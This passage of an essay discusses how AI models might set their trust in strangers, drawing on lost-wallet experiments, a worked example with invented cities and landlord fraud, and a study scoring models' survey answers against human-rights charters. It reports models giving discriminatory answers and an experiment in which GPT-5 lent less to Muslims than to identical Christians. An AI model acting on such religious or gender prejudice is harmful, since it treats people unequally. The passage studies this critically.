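Matching is harder to defend when the user wants to know whether a stranger is honest. The user in Bogotá already knows that people there are wary and needs to know whether this offer is genuine. Copying local distrust could also help preserve it. Yao and Murnighan's experiments suggest that good experiences with outsiders build trust, and people would have fewer of them if assistants always advised against relying on strangers.

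### Calibrating trust to evidence

A model could instead base its trust on how often people prove reliable. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* argues that people's trust in AI should likewise depend on how reliable it is. Models can be fluent and persuasive but wrong, so encouraging people to trust them as much as possible would lead to overreliance. But people who trust them too little lose the benefit of using them. The same reasoning applies to a model's trust in people.

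In its simplest form, calibration would give a model one level of trust for the whole world. The lost-wallet experiments count against both this approach and copying local opinion. Actual return rates were on average 1.8 times what people expected, and they differed so much between countries that a single global figure would be far off in many places. Two invented cities show how each approach can fail:

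| | City A (%) | City B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets that residents expect people to return | 15 | 40 |
| Wallets that people return | 30 | 70 |
| Estimate from one global level | 50 | 50 |
| Residents' expectation multiplied by 1.8 | 27 | 72 |

Residents correctly predict which city is more honest, but they underestimate honesty in both. A model that assumed the global level would overestimate honesty by 20 points in City A and underestimate it by 20 points in City B. If it instead used residents' expectations and corrected for their usual pessimism, it would come within three points of the actual level in each city. A model can thus use local opinion as evidence without adopting it.

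Real corrections would be less accurate, because 1.8 is an average and applies only to lost wallets. The people who ask for deposits online also aren't a random sample of a city. Suppose 99 of a city's 100 landlords are honest and post one advertisement each, while the other is a fraudster who posts 50. About a third of the advertisements are then fraudulent. A user who paid the $200 deposit without a viewing would, on average, lose slightly more than they gained, even though almost every landlord is honest. A calibrated model would need data on how often advertisements like this one are genuine, and perhaps nobody has collected it.

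Even with a perfect estimate, what the user should do would depend on how easily they can afford to lose $200. Any fixed level of trust can also be exploited, because dishonest sellers who learn what satisfies a widely used agent can do only that much.

### Following a common standard

A standard such as human rights could stop a model from copying a society's prejudices along with its caution. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* tested whether models that resemble WEIRD societies less also give more answers that violate human rights. The researchers gave World Values Survey questions to five models, all of which now have much newer successors. Three of the models then judged whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two judged it to be one. These verdicts matched the final human judgments for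 91% of a sample of 150 answers. The table shows the percentage of answers that violated each document.

| Model | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

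GPT-4 did best on human rights, but the results are weak evidence that resembling WEIRD societies was the reason. The study concludes that models least like WEIRD countries were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. BLOOM and Qwen, the two models that resembled those countries least, exceeded GPT-4's rate by roughly that much under the Universal Declaration. But GPT-3.5 resembled WEIRD countries most, and its rate was almost the same as Qwen's. Under the Southeast Asian declaration, GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of all.

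Some of the violations are also questionable. GPT-4 and BLOOM received one for answering that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, which reports an abuse without approving of it. By contrast, BLOOM and Llama-3 gave a plainly discriminatory answer when they agreed that a man who can't father children is not a real man.

Human rights don't determine how much a model should trust people or institutions. GPT-3.5 expressed "quite a lot" of confidence in the police, as did 60% of Germans but only 31% of Libyans. A Libyan who distrusts the police may be right about them, even though the study associates WEIRD answers like GPT-3.5's with human rights and progressive ideals.

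Rights are more useful for deciding which facts about a stranger a model may consider. In Lerman and Dover's experiment, GPT-5 lent less to Muslims than to otherwise identical Christians. A ban on religious discrimination would rule that out even in a society where most people shared the prejudice. Other cases are harder to settle. Two researchers on the human rights study checked the sample of answers by hand and disagreed about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is a personal preference. A model would face much the same question if the neighbour's guest at the front door seemed to be on drugs.
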